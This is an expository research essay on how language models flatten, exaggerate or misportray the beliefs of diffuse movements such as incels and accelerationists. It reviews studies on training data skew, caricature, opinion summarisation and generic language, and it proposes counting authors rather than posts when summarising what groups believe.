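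Even if the 406 think like everyone else, the million posts are a smaller sample than they appear. Suppose everyone within each group, the 406 and the other posters, posted equally often, and each person stuck to one opinion. The posts would then measure opinion about as precisely as a poll of 720 people. Posting within each group is surely unequal, so the real number is lower.

CCDH found misogynist, racist, antisemitic or anti-LGBTQ+ language in over a fifth of the forum's posts. In the discussions of rape that its researchers examined, 89% of posters supported it.

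Costello, Whittaker and Thomas (2025), in *The Dual Pathways Hypothesis of Incel Harm*, surveyed 561 incels in Britain and the United States. A quarter thought violence against people who harm incels was sometimes or often justified, including 5.5% who thought it often was. On average, respondents leaned slightly left. The researchers also asked about the "80/20 rule", a popular incel belief that 80% of women desire only 20% of men. Of the respondents, 64% agreed with it, and 81% correctly thought most incels did. But a description that lists the rule as something "incels believe" leaves out the third or so who didn't agree.

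The two sources don't directly show that heavy posters explain the difference between the forum and the survey. They address different questions, so nobody can compute r from them. Costello and colleagues cite research finding that incels' online behaviour is often a hostile performance, so even the heavy posters may not believe everything they write. Survey respondents may also have softened their answers. And *Predicting harm among incels (involuntary celibates)*, the UK government's report on the same survey, describes networking, such as time spent on forums, as having a very small effect on harmful attitudes. That is evidence against assuming that the most involved incels are far more extreme than the rest, although people can spend time on a forum without posting.

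The survey clearly reached quieter people. Respondents who used forums and social media to contact other incels said they seldom created content, with averages below 2 on a five-point scale.

Its sample also has problems. The researchers recruited through social media, podcasts and incel forums, and the main forum's administrator circulated the link. They paid participants £20 or $20 and had to discard 103 submissions as duplicate, careless or ineligible. Nobody knows how well the remaining 561 represent incels, because the total number of incels is unknown. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Costello put the main forum's active users at roughly 20,000, rising at times to perhaps 100,000. Another witness described a broader group, young men who feel excluded from relationships, and thought they could number in the millions worldwide.

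An earlier survey by ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, recruited 272 respondents through an incel forum. Such a survey counts each respondent once, however often they post, but it can't reach incels who left the forum or never joined. It may also depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the site. Costello and colleagues mention a team that made the forum's administrator a co-author, which led other scholars to raise concerns about collusion.

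### From posts to training text

A model learns only from the posts that a crawler could reach and its developers' filters kept. Bans, forum rules, access limits and deletions all affect which of a movement's posts a crawler can collect. Reddit banned its main incel community in 2017, and the forum that CCDH studied started in response. The forum admits only men who are incels, and its rules forbid members to discuss their romantic experiences, so a man who found a girlfriend and changed his mind can't say so there. The forum's Discord server is open by invitation to people with at least 400 posts, which keeps out crawlers and members who post little. A large number of the forum's posts disappeared in February 2022, so a crawl from that January would differ from one in March.

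Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, but some open corpora exist. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched one of them, Dolma, for extremist speech. They had four language models judge a random sample of 200,000 documents against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from scholars. Another model rechecked the flagged documents. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents flagged at both stages and classed 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech.

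About half of the 30 texts the expert checked were genuinely extremist, so Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the sample contained around 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from code, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, the corpus would contain hundreds of thousands. Since one expert checked just 30 texts, chance alone could move the estimate by about a third in either direction. The researchers treat their figure as a minimum because the method also misses any extremist text that the models failed to flag.

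Four of the 30 texts were news reports about extremists, even though two rounds of automated screening had selected for speech by extremists. None of the 30 was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have removed jihadist material to comply with regulation, or that it was scarce on the sites in this corpus. If removal is the reason, a model trained on Dolma would learn about jihadists mostly from what other people have written about them.

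The same thing can happen to a movement that nobody censors. Its adherents may write mainly in chat groups and on platforms that crawlers can't read, while journalists, academics and campaigners write about it on the open web. A count of documents that mention the movement would mostly measure outsiders' interest in it. Heavy posters can also influence what outsiders write. The Bath researchers traced talk of mass deportations on X to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. Politicians on the right later took it up and brought it into mainstream debate, though the researchers caution against concluding that the accounts caused this. The idea would still have appeared in the training data of a model that learned only from newspapers.

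Some of the threads in the Dolma sample had lost the breaks between posts, so several people's comments looked like one person's text. In those threads, nobody can count the authors or tell who posted most. Removing duplicate documents, a common step in building a corpus, doesn't correct for heavy posters either, because it removes copies of the same text but not one enthusiast's many rewordings of the same point.

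### From training text to answers

The closest evidence on whether such skews reach a model's answers comes from policy issues. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three families of models with open training data. For each of eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, they measured how far the political documents in the training data supported a policy and how consistently the model supported it when asked. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

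These correlations suggest that models repeat the balance of their training text, but the evidence is limited. Each correlation rests on eight points, and for one model, Pythia, it wasn't statistically significant. The pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably have matched a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that changing the data would change the answers. They also asked models to take positions, which is a different task from describing what a group believes. A model could favour generous welfare and still report correctly that most members of some group oppose it.

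The result on filtering probably carries over better. The more heavily curated corpora leaned the same way as the others on all eight issues, though the strength of the lean differed on some. There is no reason to expect filters for spam and badly written pages to correct for who posts most. The lean was stronger in the text for assistant training, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one, compared with about two to one in pretraining text.

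### When search finds little

Searching the web avoids some of these problems, since an assistant can easily find a survey of 561 people if it thinks to look. But most diffuse movements have no survey and little careful reporting. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes how chatbots handled topics that reputable sources had barely covered. In April 2025, researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Russian disinformation, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, but 8% cited websites from a pro-Kremlin network, nearly all in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not reported. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had cited poor sources because good ones were missing. About a third of the answers that cited the network without endorsing its claims presented it as one side of "conflicting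 reports".

The test was small, newer assistants have replaced those chatbots, and the questions weren't about movements. Still, a movement's private vocabulary is a narrow topic with few good sources. The incel forum links to an encyclopedia-style site that explains incel theories to new members. An assistant that searches for one of the movement's terms could easily land there, and the page would look like a neutral reference work even though the movement's most committed members wrote it. CCDH also found the network's sites on the first page of Google results for searches about body image and unemployment, so someone could find them without looking for incels.

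An assistant can reduce the risk by searching with outsiders' terms as well as the movement's own, looking for surveys, and checking who runs a page before treating it as a reference. If it finds only one camp's pages, the assistant should say so in its answer.

### Linking posting volume to a description

Nobody in this research measured every step, from posting volume to a model's description of a movement, for the same group. It is well established that some people post far more than others. The evidence for the later steps is limited to a small check of one corpus, a correlation across eight policy issues and a test of 13 prompts.

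To test this directly, researchers could start with a movement that has a good survey and many posts in an open corpus. They would pick beliefs that are much more or less common in the posts than among adherents, then ask a model trained on that corpus what percentage of adherents hold each one. If its estimates matched the posts, heavy posters would be the likely cause. If they matched the survey, the survey might have been in its training data, which researchers could check by searching the corpus. A better but more expensive test would train two copies of a small model, one on all the posts and one on a few posts from each author, and compare their descriptions of the movement. This would require a corpus that records who wrote each post.

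## How models make a movement look more unified than it is

A model's description could make a movement's adherents look more alike than they are even if the model had learned from exactly one post by each of them, so that heavy posters couldn't skew the record. The model might flatten them by reporting the most common view as if everyone held it, or exaggerate whatever sets them apart from other people. It might also misportray them, which in this research means portraying a group as outsiders see it when the reader wanted the members' own view. Any of these errors can produce invented coherence, whether the model is describing a movement from memory or summarising posts that someone has given it.

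### Why one view crowds out the others

Pretraining rewards a model for learning competing views in the proportions in which they appear in its training text. A common explanation for why models make movements look unified, that training rewards them for producing the likeliest text, is therefore only half right for pretraining. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that 60% of sentences about what the invented Slowpath movement wants mention government licences for apps, and 40% mention voluntary delays. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that puts 95% on licences has an average penalty of 1.23, because its penalty is large on the sentences that mention delays.

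If the model writes each user a single answer, picking continuations in proportion to their probability, 60 of every 100 users will read that Slowpath wants licences and 40 that it wants voluntary delays. None will read that its adherents disagree, unless sentences about the disagreement were also common in the training text. Developers can lower the model's "temperature" setting to make it favour likelier words more strongly, in which case nearly all 100 users will read that Slowpath wants licences.

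A model rewarded for agreeing with people earns the most reward by always giving the most common view, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. Suppose that a share p₁ of people hold the first view, p₂ the second and so on, and that the model gives these views with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. The chance that its answer matches a random person's view is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, which is at most the largest p, and the model reaches that maximum by giving the most common view every time. If three views have 50%, 30% and 20% support, always giving the first matches 50% of people, while giving all three in proportion to their support matches only 38% on average.

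Pretraining doesn't reward a model for matching people's views, but assistant training might, since people often prefer answers they agree with. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that aligned models show less conceptual diversity than the instruction-following versions they started from, and far less than human populations.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from a 2020 American election survey, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They gave each model descriptions of 395 kinds of respondent, defined by sex, race, education and religion. The models' answers varied much less than real people's, especially on immigration. Sampling temperature can't explain this, because the researchers worked from the models' underlying probabilities.

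The models' answers about subgroups were also inconsistent. When the descriptions left out religion, GPT-4's main answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one. When they included religion, its main answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Both sets of descriptions covered the same population, so the totals should have agreed. A model's accounts of a movement's factions may likewise be inconsistent with its account of the whole movement, and asking for both is an easy way to check.

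### Models speaking as members of a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is the best-known study of flattening and misportrayal, and it used models from 2023. Wang and her colleagues recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities. They asked members of each group questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and asked outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would. They then told four models, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each identity.

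All four models gave less varied answers than the real members on every question and nearly every measure. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and in 100 attempts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of them. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns, while one non-binary participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

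Wang and colleagues found that models misportrayed some groups and not others. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border, something a sighted person might imagine such a person saying. For each identity, the researchers made 24 comparisons on the question about life in America, using six measures and four models. The models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, the effect disappeared.

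Wang and colleagues' explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group is often written about the group rather than by its members. White people rarely mention being White, for instance, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. But authors' names tend to appear with their text. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to what Black men had written themselves.

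If this is right, misportrayal should be worse for outside labels such as TESCREAL, which hardly anyone uses for themselves, than for names adherents put in their own profiles. Asking a model what particular authors have written would also be better than asking it to speak as a typical adherent. Both are guesses, since the study covered only demographic groups.

Newer models still vary less than people do. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which models imitated individual people. The imitations varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the best simulation of people inventing metaphors, with 75.3% of the human group's diversity. Raising the temperature increased diversity at first, but diversity levelled off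 below that of the least varied human group, and the writing became less fluent. Inventing metaphors is very different from describing beliefs, so the percentage itself is weak evidence about how models describe movements.

Answering "What do they believe?" also differs from speaking as a member, because the assistant has to predict what other people think. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested a task closer to this in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked people what they saw in abstract art and Rorschach inkblots, and asked other people to predict what a group such as Republicans or introverts would see. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2 model did both tasks too. The two models then classified each set of answers as belonging to one of two groups, with 50% accuracy expected by chance.

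Guesses of political party were right 46% to 49% of the time on people's own answers, so Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things. Accuracy rose to between 57% and 65% on people's predictions about the parties, and to between 84% and 90% on GPT-4o mini's predictions. People predicted a difference that wasn't there, and the model predicted a much larger one. Further training on participants' real answers didn't fix this.

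Both models were small and are now old. Inkblots are also an extreme case, since the model had no facts about group differences to draw on, whereas a movement's adherents do share some unusual beliefs. But the case of a movement with only a few articles about it may be closer to the inkblot case than to that of the Republican Party.

### Distinctive views and common views

Where groups do differ, a model can start from the real difference and stretch it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, borrow an explanation from psychology. People tend to judge a group by the traits that distinguish it, even when few members have them. For a trait a, the likelihood ratio measures how distinctive it is:

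P(a | group) / P(a | others)

About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. Red hair comes to mind when people picture the Irish because it is over five times as common among them, even though about nine in ten don't have it.

Suppose that 10% of a movement's members want to abolish patents, compared with 1% of other people, and that 90% of members think technology improves life, compared with 75% of other people. Members are then 10 times as likely as other people to want patents abolished, but only 1.2 times as likely to think technology improves life. Wanting to abolish patents is therefore the better clue that someone belongs to the movement, even though far fewer members hold that view. If a model puts that view at the top of a list of the movement's beliefs, readers will assume that most members agree.

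The ratio also depends on who the "others" are. Many articles contrast accelerationists with people who want to pause AI, which draws attention to what divides the two camps and away from the assumptions they share. Comparing accelerationists with the general public would do the opposite.

A second formula describes how a predicted average moves away from the contrast group:

predicted mean = (1 + g) × group mean − g × contrast mean

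Here g is the amount of exaggeration, with zero meaning none. On a seven-point scale, suppose the group's true average is 4.8, the contrast group's is 3.2, and g is 0.5. The prediction for the group is 1.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 5.6. If the same g applies in the other direction, the prediction for the contrast group is 2.4. The gap has doubled, from 1.6 points to 3.2. In general, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2g.

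Jeoung and colleagues estimated g from ten questions in an American election survey. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale for each issue, and respondents had also placed the two parties. Six models then placed the parties too. The average g was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. The two newest models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, were closer to people, at 0.59 and 0.76. For both people and models, g varied widely between questions.

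One weakness is that the models placed "the Democratic Party", while the true averages came from Democrats describing themselves. A party's platform can be further from the centre than its voters are, so part of the apparent exaggeration may be an accurate placement of the party. This can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did, because the people had answered the same question about the parties. The question "What does the movement believe?" is similarly ambiguous, because it could be about prominent writers or ordinary adherents.

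The researchers tried three changes to the prompt. They warned the model about the mental shortcut, asked it for reasons, or showed it its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision. To score each change, they divided the likelihood ratio of the answer the model treated as most distinctive by how common that answer actually was in the group. A high score suggests the model has emphasised something distinctive but rare.

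| Model | No change | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three changes helped the four older models a lot. They did little for Qwen2.5, and the warning made Llama 3 worse. The survey respondents' own answers scored 18, because real groups have some rare and distinctive views, so the goal shouldn't be to push the score as low as possible. Asking for reasons is a sensible default because it lowered the score for every model tested, though only slightly for the two newest. Giving the model the actual percentages, where someone has measured them, addresses the problem more directly.

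### Measuring caricature

Models also exaggerate in free text, where there are no scale ratings to average. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as text that exaggerates the traits that make its subject identifiable. To test for caricature, they had GPT-4 write 100 forum comments on a topic as, for example, a conservative. They compared these with comments it wrote as an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and as a conservative on no particular topic.

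They first trained a classifier to tell the conservative's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it can't, the comments aren't a caricature. If it can, the next step places all three sets of comments on a line that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the conservative. Call the average position of the comments under test s, that of the unspecified person's comments t, and that of the conservative's comments on no topic p. Then

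exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

A score of 0 means the comments stick to the topic as closely as anyone's would. A score of 1 means they could have been written without knowing the topic. With s = 0.25, t = −0.2 and p = 0.4, the score is 0.75.

Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as how to overcome a fear of driving. Models generally caricatured political, non-white and non-binary identities more than men and women. So "What do accelerationists think about health?" will probably get slogans about progress, while a question about how fast regulators should approve AI-designed drugs is more likely to get a real answer.

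A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote comments as a woman, one praised a new vacuum cleaner, but the comments still scored low because they stayed on topic.

### Summarising posts in hand

A model given real posts doesn't need to remember or guess, but it can still lose the less common views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 models that summarised public opinions on ten questions. For two of the questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether they thought they differed from most Americans.

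The study scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1. On tariffs, scores for people who thought they were in the minority were up to 0.08 lower than for the rest. On AI, the gap was about 0.02. These gaps are modest, but the best and worst models differed by at most 0.1 on this measure. For people picked at random instead, the gap almost vanished.

Some people who felt they were in the minority held ordinary views, such as being unsure about tariffs, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either group were in both, yet most models also represented the unusual opinions worse, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

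A model that the researchers had trained on human ratings did the scoring, and it agreed with people only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48). Some gap is also reasonable, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will cover rare views more briefly. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then stopped improving, so more material didn't solve the problem. If someone pastes 1,000 posts into a prompt and asks for a summary, many of those posts probably won't improve it.

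It may be better to settle what the sources say before the model starts to write. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews. A model first recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the pacing and so on. A separate program then found the description of the film that disagreed least with the critics taken together, and a model put that description into prose.

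This made weak models much better at showing disagreement. On a ten-point scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the smallest Llama model's score for preserving contrasts rose from 1.2 when it combined the reviews itself to 6.4 with the new method. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1, though it got slightly better at reporting who was positive and who was negative. A strong model may not need the extra step, at least for film reviews.

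The merging step can also hide a minority. If six critics praise the pacing and four attack it, calling the pacing good contradicts four critics and calling it bad contradicts six. A program that picks the position with the fewest disagreements will choose "good", and the model will receive no information about the other four critics. For a movement, it makes sense to keep sorting separate from writing but to give the model the count for each position instead of one merged position.

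Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, classify reviews or posts on X by features such as topic and sentiment, select a small sample with the same mix, and have a model summarise it. This preserves the proportions of posts rather than people, so if ten people wrote half of the posts, they will have written roughly half of the sample too.

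### Counting authors before writing

The following procedure keeps the useful parts of these methods and counts people.

1. Extract the claims. For each post, record the author, the date and what the author asserts, in words close to the original. Mark jokes and quotations, since someone who repeats a slogan to mock it doesn't support it.
2. Group them. Put two claims together only if the author of one would accept the other as a restatement. "License all apps" and "license apps for children" belong in different groups.
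3. Count authors. Each author counts once for a view, however many posts they wrote about it, and someone who changed their mind counts under their latest view. An ordinary program should do the counting, since language models can lose track over hundreds of posts.
4. Keep dissent. Look for small groups of claims that contradict a large one, and keep any that pass a stated threshold, such as 5% of authors. Keep the undecided as a group too.
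5. Write from the table. Give the model the counts and a few typical posts from each group, then check every statement about agreement against the counts.

Suppose 200 authors wrote 1,000 posts about a proposal. Ten wrote 500 posts in favour of view A. The other 190 wrote the remaining 500, all posting equally often. Among these 190 authors, 60 hold view A, 90 hold view B and 40 are undecided.

| | Posts | Share of posts | Authors | Share of authors |
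| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View A | 658 | 66% | 70 | 35% |
| View B | 237 | 24% | 90 | 45% |
| Undecided | 105 | 11% | 40 | 20% |

A fair summary would count people: "Of the 200 people who posted, 45% supported B, 35% supported A and 20% were undecided. Ten supporters of A wrote half of the posts." A summary that counted posts instead would wrongly say that most people support A.

Counting authors also limits the distortion from duplicate accounts if there are only a few. If the ten busiest authors were really one person, A's share of authors would fall only from 35% to 32%. A hundred fake accounts would distort the share much more. The count also excludes adherents who never posted, so the summary should describe "people who posted" rather than the movement.

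None of these studies tested the whole procedure. The second step is probably the weakest, because a model that groups claims too broadly can hide a disagreement before anyone counts it. Someone should read a sample of posts from each group and look for any whose authors would object to being grouped together.

### Simulated debates

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason not to trust agreement among copies of a model that play different adherents when there are no posts to summarise. Shao took 100 real online discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. One AI agent stood in for each participant and started from the answer that participant had given before the discussion.

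In the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, everyone ended up with the same answer 51% of the time. Simulated versions of these groups did so 85% of the time when a DeepSeek model ran in chat mode and 96% when it ran in reasoning mode. Agreement wasn't a sign of being right, since 74% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer when Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words.

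In the simulated groups, only 0.2% of agents never posted, compared with about 20% of the human participants. A simulated movement would therefore have almost no quiet adherents.

Unlike a logic puzzle, most disputes inside movements have no correct answer. In Shao's small test on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, the error went the other way, and the agents kept to their starting opinions more than the people did. The test is too small to establish much, but it means nobody can correct a simulated debate by assuming it overstates agreement. A simulation may suggest arguments to look for in real posts, but it isn't evidence of what adherents think.

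### The pull of the "core beliefs" list

People often ask what a movement's core beliefs are, and the obvious reply, a list of popular beliefs, may describe very few adherents. If 80% of adherents hold each of five beliefs, and the beliefs are independent, only about 33% hold all five. The share could be as high as 80% if the same people hold every belief, or zero if every adherent rejects exactly one. The five percentages alone can't show which is true, and readers will probably imagine a typical adherent who believes the whole list.

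Asking the model the same question again does little to show whether a movement's members agree. If it lists the same five beliefs ten times, that shows how consistent the model is, and a model that flattens differences between members will give very consistent answers.

A model can avoid implying a shared creed by listing the questions that adherents argue about, with their main answers, instead of core beliefs. A list of Slowpath's core beliefs would probably include "the government should license apps", because the organisers write most of the posts and 90% of them want it. In a list of questions, the entry might read: "Should the government license apps? Nearly all the organisers say yes, quieter adherents are evenly split, and most of those who just like the style say no." The list can also show where nearly all adherents agree.

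### Leaving out detail and claiming agreement

A fair objection is that every summary simplifies, and few people who ask a short question want the opinions of 200 authors. Wang and colleagues concede that condensing knowledge into a few answers is arguably a selling point of language models.

A description can leave out detail without claiming agreement. "Slowpath adherents want apps licensed" is false as a general claim, because only 46% of people who use the name want licensing. "Slowpath adherents disagree about licensing apps" is about the same length, and it stays true when someone adds how many people are on each side and why. A writer can test a sentence by adding the missing detail and checking whether the sentence is still true.

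A summary can pass this test and still mislead. "Some adherents want apps licensed" is true, but if the answer stops there, readers will think licensing is the movement's position. Even a very short reply should include any disagreement that would change the answer to the user's question, but other disagreements can wait until the user asks for more.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and make a movement look more divided than it is. If 190 of the 200 authors had supported A and ten had supported B, it would be accurate to write "nearly everyone who posted supports A." Giving each side a paragraph of equal length would wrongly suggest an even split.

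## Saying who holds a view, and on what evidence

The sentence "Incels believe in the 80/20 rule" is hard to check because it doesn't specify which incels, how many or when. The incel survey supports a better sentence: "In a survey of 561 incels in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, 64% agreed that 80% of women desire only 20% of men." Readers can check this against the survey.

To make "they believe X" checkable, a writer has to specify who "they" are, add a number or a quantity word such as "most", report X in words those people would accept, and give a date. The writer often has to replace "believe" too, with something safer such as "wrote", "signed" or "told a pollster", because that is usually what the evidence shows.

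### What each kind of evidence supports

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. A post is excellent evidence of what its author wrote but nearly useless for showing what most adherents think. The table ranks evidence roughly from strongest to weakest for claims about how common a view is across a movement.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
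| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of adherents | How common a view was among the people it reached | What everyone else thinks |
| Count of authors in a set of posts | How common a view was among people who posted there | What quiet adherents think |
| Scholar's study based on interviews or fieldwork | An informed outsider's reading of what adherents mean and where they differ | Usually, how common each view is |
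| Widely shared essay | What its author thinks, and that the essay had influence | Whether the people who read it agreed |
| One post | What one account wrote on one day | Whether anyone else agrees, and sometimes whether the author meant it |
| Critic's account | What the critic objects to | Whether adherents hold the view |

For a question about what adherents mean by a slogan, the scholar's study would move to the top.

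People often treat a popular essay as a movement's creed, even though some of those who shared it did so to argue with it and others liked only one paragraph. A model can report that thousands of people shared the essay if the count is right, but it shouldn't take that as evidence that thousands agree with the writer.

Critics' accounts are useful partly because critics collect quotations. An assistant can trace a quotation to the original and cite that for what the quoted person wrote. An accurate quotation may still be unrepresentative, because critics have an incentive to choose the worst ones.

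*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an EBU and BBC study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged answers to news questions, includes an answer based on inadequate evidence. When asked why East Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party, ChatGPT relied on a Reddit thread titled "Why is East Germany so obsessed with the AfD?" The thread shows how some Reddit users explain other people's votes. Their explanations may be good, but they aren't evidence of what the voters think.

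### Statements with no quantity

A generic statement makes a claim about a group without giving a quantity, as in "ravens are black" or "accelerationists oppose regulation". The psychologists Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman showed in 2010 that people accept such statements on weak evidence but read them as applying to nearly every member of the group. In *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (2022), Cella, Marchak and colleagues describe the original experiment and repeat it with groups of people.

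The 2010 experiment used invented animals so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated, on average, that about 95% of lorches have them. Other participants learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, and judged whether the same sentence was true. For each person, the researchers averaged the percentages at which they answered "true". The average across people was about 70%.

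The second figure is an average of the percentages at which people answered "true", so it doesn't mean that they required 70%. Someone who answers "true" at 50%, 70% and 90% scores 70%, while someone who answers "true" every time, even at 10%, scores 50%. When the sentence began with "most", the gap between the two tasks disappeared.

Cella and colleagues ran four studies with 665 participants. In one, 213 Americans answered questions about unfamiliar animals or unfamiliar groups of people living on a remote island. The gap was about as large for people as for animals, even though participants in a separate check expected members of a human group to vary more than members of an animal species. "They believe" may therefore mislead even readers who know that a movement is diverse.

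The traits in that study, such as having large tonsils or sleeping under trees, are very different from political beliefs. Readers who already know something about a movement may also make lower estimates than people who have just heard of an imaginary tribe. So the 95% figure probably doesn't apply exactly to these movements, but readers probably still err in the same direction.

Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted generic statements about animals more readily when the trait was dangerous. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (*The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, 2024) found the same effect in three experiments, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size. If this effect extends to movements, readers will accept "they attack people" on weaker evidence than "they run food banks".

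These results suggest how an exaggeration can spread without anyone lying. A reporter who knows that 30% of a movement's adherents hold some view writes "adherents think", which seems true to her. Her readers conclude that nearly all adherents hold it, and so does anyone who reads an assistant's summary of her article. Adding "according to the newspaper" doesn't help, because the claim still has no quantity. If an assistant finds only generic statements in its sources, it should mention that none gives a number.

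### Some, many and most

The table shows what evidence each quantity word needs, with the invented Slowpath movement as the example. As before, 46% of the 1,000 people who use its name want the government to license apps.

| Word | Evidence it needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some | Statements by a few people whom the writer can point to | "Some Slowpath adherents want the government to license apps, including two of the organisers." |
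| Many | A count of separate people that is large, even if nobody knows the total | "Many Slowpath adherents want the government to license apps, and 300 have signed a petition for it." |
| Most | A survey or full count in which clearly more than half of a stated group agree | "Most of Slowpath's organisers and regular posters want the government to license apps (180 of 200)." |

The last sentence covers only organisers and regular posters because "most Slowpath adherents" would be false.

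Almost any opinion has some supporters in a movement with thousands of adherents, so "some adherents believe" conveys very little unless the model also says who they are. "Many" can mean a large number or a large share. Three hundred signatures would be 30% of a movement with 1,000 adherents but 1% of one with 30,000, so the model should give the number, and the total if it is known.

A random sample has to show more than a bare majority to support "most", because chance affects the result. The figure should be above about 60% with 100 respondents, 55% with 400, and 53% with 1,000. The 64% in the incel survey is well above the threshold, but these thresholds account only for chance, and the incel sample wasn't random. The survey therefore supports only a claim about "most of the incels surveyed".

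Percentages also need the right denominator. In an answer that the EBU and BBC study examined, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which implies a share of 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, so the share was 25 of 29, or 86%. Someone makes the same mistake by finding 25 adherents who support a proposal and dividing by everyone in the forum, because this counts people who never mentioned the proposal as opponents.

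### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's editors have had to describe disputed groups using sources of very mixed quality, and several of their rules also work well for language models. Wikipedia's guidance on when to cite recommends in-text attribution, which means naming the speaker in the sentence itself, particularly for a person's published opinions or words. Readers can then see that a statement is one person's view without opening a footnote.

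Wikipedia's 2009 neutrality policy rejected "some people believe" as a way of reporting an opinion, calling it "mass attribution". The policy required a source for a group's opinion to describe accurately how large the group was. For most diffuse movements, no such source exists. An assistant that followed the rule strictly could report only the views of named individuals and organisations, which is often the right fallback.

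Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to remove unsourced or poorly sourced claims that could damage the reputation of a living person or existing group. It also restricts self-published sources, such as personal blogs and social media posts. In general, editors may use someone's posts as evidence about that person but not about other people, and they shouldn't base an article mainly on such posts.

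The restriction on claims about others makes sense for movements too, because one adherent's post isn't evidence of what the others believe. The limit on how much an article can rely on posts works badly when posts are a movement's primary texts. Editors would have to rely on journalists, scholars and critics, nearly all of them outsiders, and would probably produce the misportrayal that Wang and colleagues found in models. An assistant does better to quote adherents' posts as evidence of what those adherents wrote, and to use outside sources for context and for claims about the movement as a whole.

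Wikipedia's no original research policy also forbids combining sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. Wikipedia illustrates this with two facts about the United Nations: its stated objective is to maintain peace, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. From these same facts, a writer can imply that the UN has failed by joining them with "but", or that it has succeeded by writing "only 160 wars".

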